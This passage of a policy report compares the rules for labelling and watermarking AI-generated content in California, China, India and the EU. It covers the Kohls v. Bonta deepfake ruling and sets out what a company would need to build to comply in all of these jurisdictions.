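Christopher Kohls, who posts political parodies as "Mr Reagan", raised this objection in *Kohls v. Bonta*. His parody of a campaign advertisement used an AI clone of Kamala Harris's voice, and Elon Musk shared it in July 2024. California then passed AB 2839, which banned deceptive AI-altered election content in the 120 days before an election and required a label on satire. Kohls sued, and on 2 October 2024 Judge John Mendez blocked the law while the case continued. The state didn't appeal, according to HLLI's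 *Kohls v. Bonta*, an account by Kohls's lawyers.

HLLI's *Judge blocks Newsom’s new ‘anti-parody’ law* reports that Mendez considered the labelling requirement as problematic as the rest of the law and noted the long history of satire in American politics. A compulsory label can spoil a parody by announcing the joke, and it inserts the government's words into a citizen's political message. But a label is much milder than a ban, and voters have an obvious interest in knowing that a candidate never said what they just heard.

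In *Kohls v. Bonta*, Mendez (2025) ruled for Kohls and the other challengers on 29 August 2025. He accepted that deepfakes may threaten elections but wrote that California "cannot preemptively sterilize political content" (The Washington Times, 2025).

Earlier that month Mendez had also struck down AB 2655, which required platforms to remove election deepfakes that users reported, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge* (2025). That decision has little bearing on labels. It didn't settle the First Amendment question and applied only to X and Rumble, according to Legal Newsline.

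The objection is much weaker against California's rules for generators. AB 2839 singled out political speech and made the speaker add a visible message. The AI Transparency Act applies whatever the subject, puts the duty on the company and doesn't change how the picture looks. Kohls could publish a marked parody with no explanation on the screen. California also deleted the visible label, the part of the law that most resembled the one Mendez rejected, though that label had been optional for users.

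A ruling on another AI law suggests that courts may treat duties on developers more leniently. In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal found that California's requirement for AI developers to publish summaries of their training data probably doesn't violate the First Amendment, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026). A hidden mark is also a factual statement about a company's product, but unlike a summary on the developer's website, it is embedded in the user's own speech.

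A satirist could still argue that the unique identifier threatens anonymous political speech, and a platform could object to having to display provenance information. Both rulings come from trial courts, whose decisions don't bind other judges. A US law modelled on China's visible label would be at greater risk, because it would require added words on political cartoons and other protected speech.

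### India's 2026 rules

India amended its rules for online services in February 2026 to cover realistic AI-made audio, pictures and video. Services that generate such content must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, add permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social networks must ask users whether their uploads are AI-made and take technical steps to check the answers. An earlier draft required the label to cover at least 10% of a picture, but the government dropped that minimum. India's approach is close to China's, but India's rules don't cover ordinary text.

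### Three laws side by side

The table compares the rules in China, California and the EU as of December 2026.

| | China | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who marks | The company that offers the generator; people who post AI content must declare it | The company that builds the generator | Providers add hidden marks; deployers add visible labels |
| Visible label | Required if the output could mislead or confuse the public | Not required | Required for deepfakes and some texts on public affairs |
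| Hidden mark | Metadata required, watermark encouraged | Required, and must be very hard to remove | Required; the Code calls for signed metadata and a watermark in files |
| Text | Covered | Not covered | Covered, with exceptions |
| Detection | Platforms check uploads; generators need no public detector | The generator's company offers a free public tool | The provider makes detection available; the Code requires it to be free |
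| Platforms | Label content as confirmed, possible or suspected AI | From 2027, show standard provenance data and don't strip it | No labelling duty under Article 50 for users' posts |
| Penalty | Set by other laws | $5,000 per violation, with each day counted separately | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |

California and the EU are closest on hidden marks. The chairs of the group that drafted the EU Code's marking rules called the two sets of rules "aligned", according to the Office of Senator Josh Becker's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026). They also said California's law had helped them define and negotiate the Code. They said this before SB 1000, but the new version of the law keeps the hidden disclosure and the free tool. The main differences are that the EU covers text and can impose much larger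 fines.

### What a company serving all three must build

A company whose chatbot writes text and makes pictures for people in Shanghai, San Francisco and Berlin could use one system of hidden marks for pictures everywhere. Each file would have Content Credentials with the details California requires, and a watermark that links back to them if the metadata is lost. The company would also have to fill in China's AIGC field.

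The company should add the Chinese field before signing the file. Content Credentials include a hash of the file, which would probably no longer match if the company added the field afterwards. A Chinese platform would cause the same problem when it added its own details to the metadata, unless its software also updated the Content Credentials.

The company would need to watermark its text in Berlin and add a visible notice to it in Shanghai. California's law requires neither for text. The company could mark text worldwide, as Anthropic does, or only in the EU, as OpenAI planned.

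The visible label for pictures should be a separate layer that the company can switch on by region. In Shanghai it would be on by default, with letters at least 5% of the length of the picture's shortest side in height. If a user asked for a copy without the label, the company would need suitable terms in its service agreement and would have to keep the logs for six months. In Berlin, the company could offer the EU icon to customers who publish deepfakes, but they would remain responsible for using it.

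A company could use one public website to check pictures under both California and EU rules if the site accepted uploads and web addresses, let other software connect to it and showed the full record. The EU would also require a text detector, which the Code allows the company to restrict to verified experts. To satisfy privacy rules, the company should keep account details out of the marks and delete uploaded files after each check.

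Even this system couldn't guarantee the same label everywhere. If a customer in San Francisco took a screenshot of a picture and a friend posted it on a Chinese platform, the screenshot would lack both kinds of metadata. The watermark might survive, but the platform would need the company's detector to read it. Otherwise the label would depend on whether the friend declared the picture AI-generated or the platform's own software detected signs that it was.
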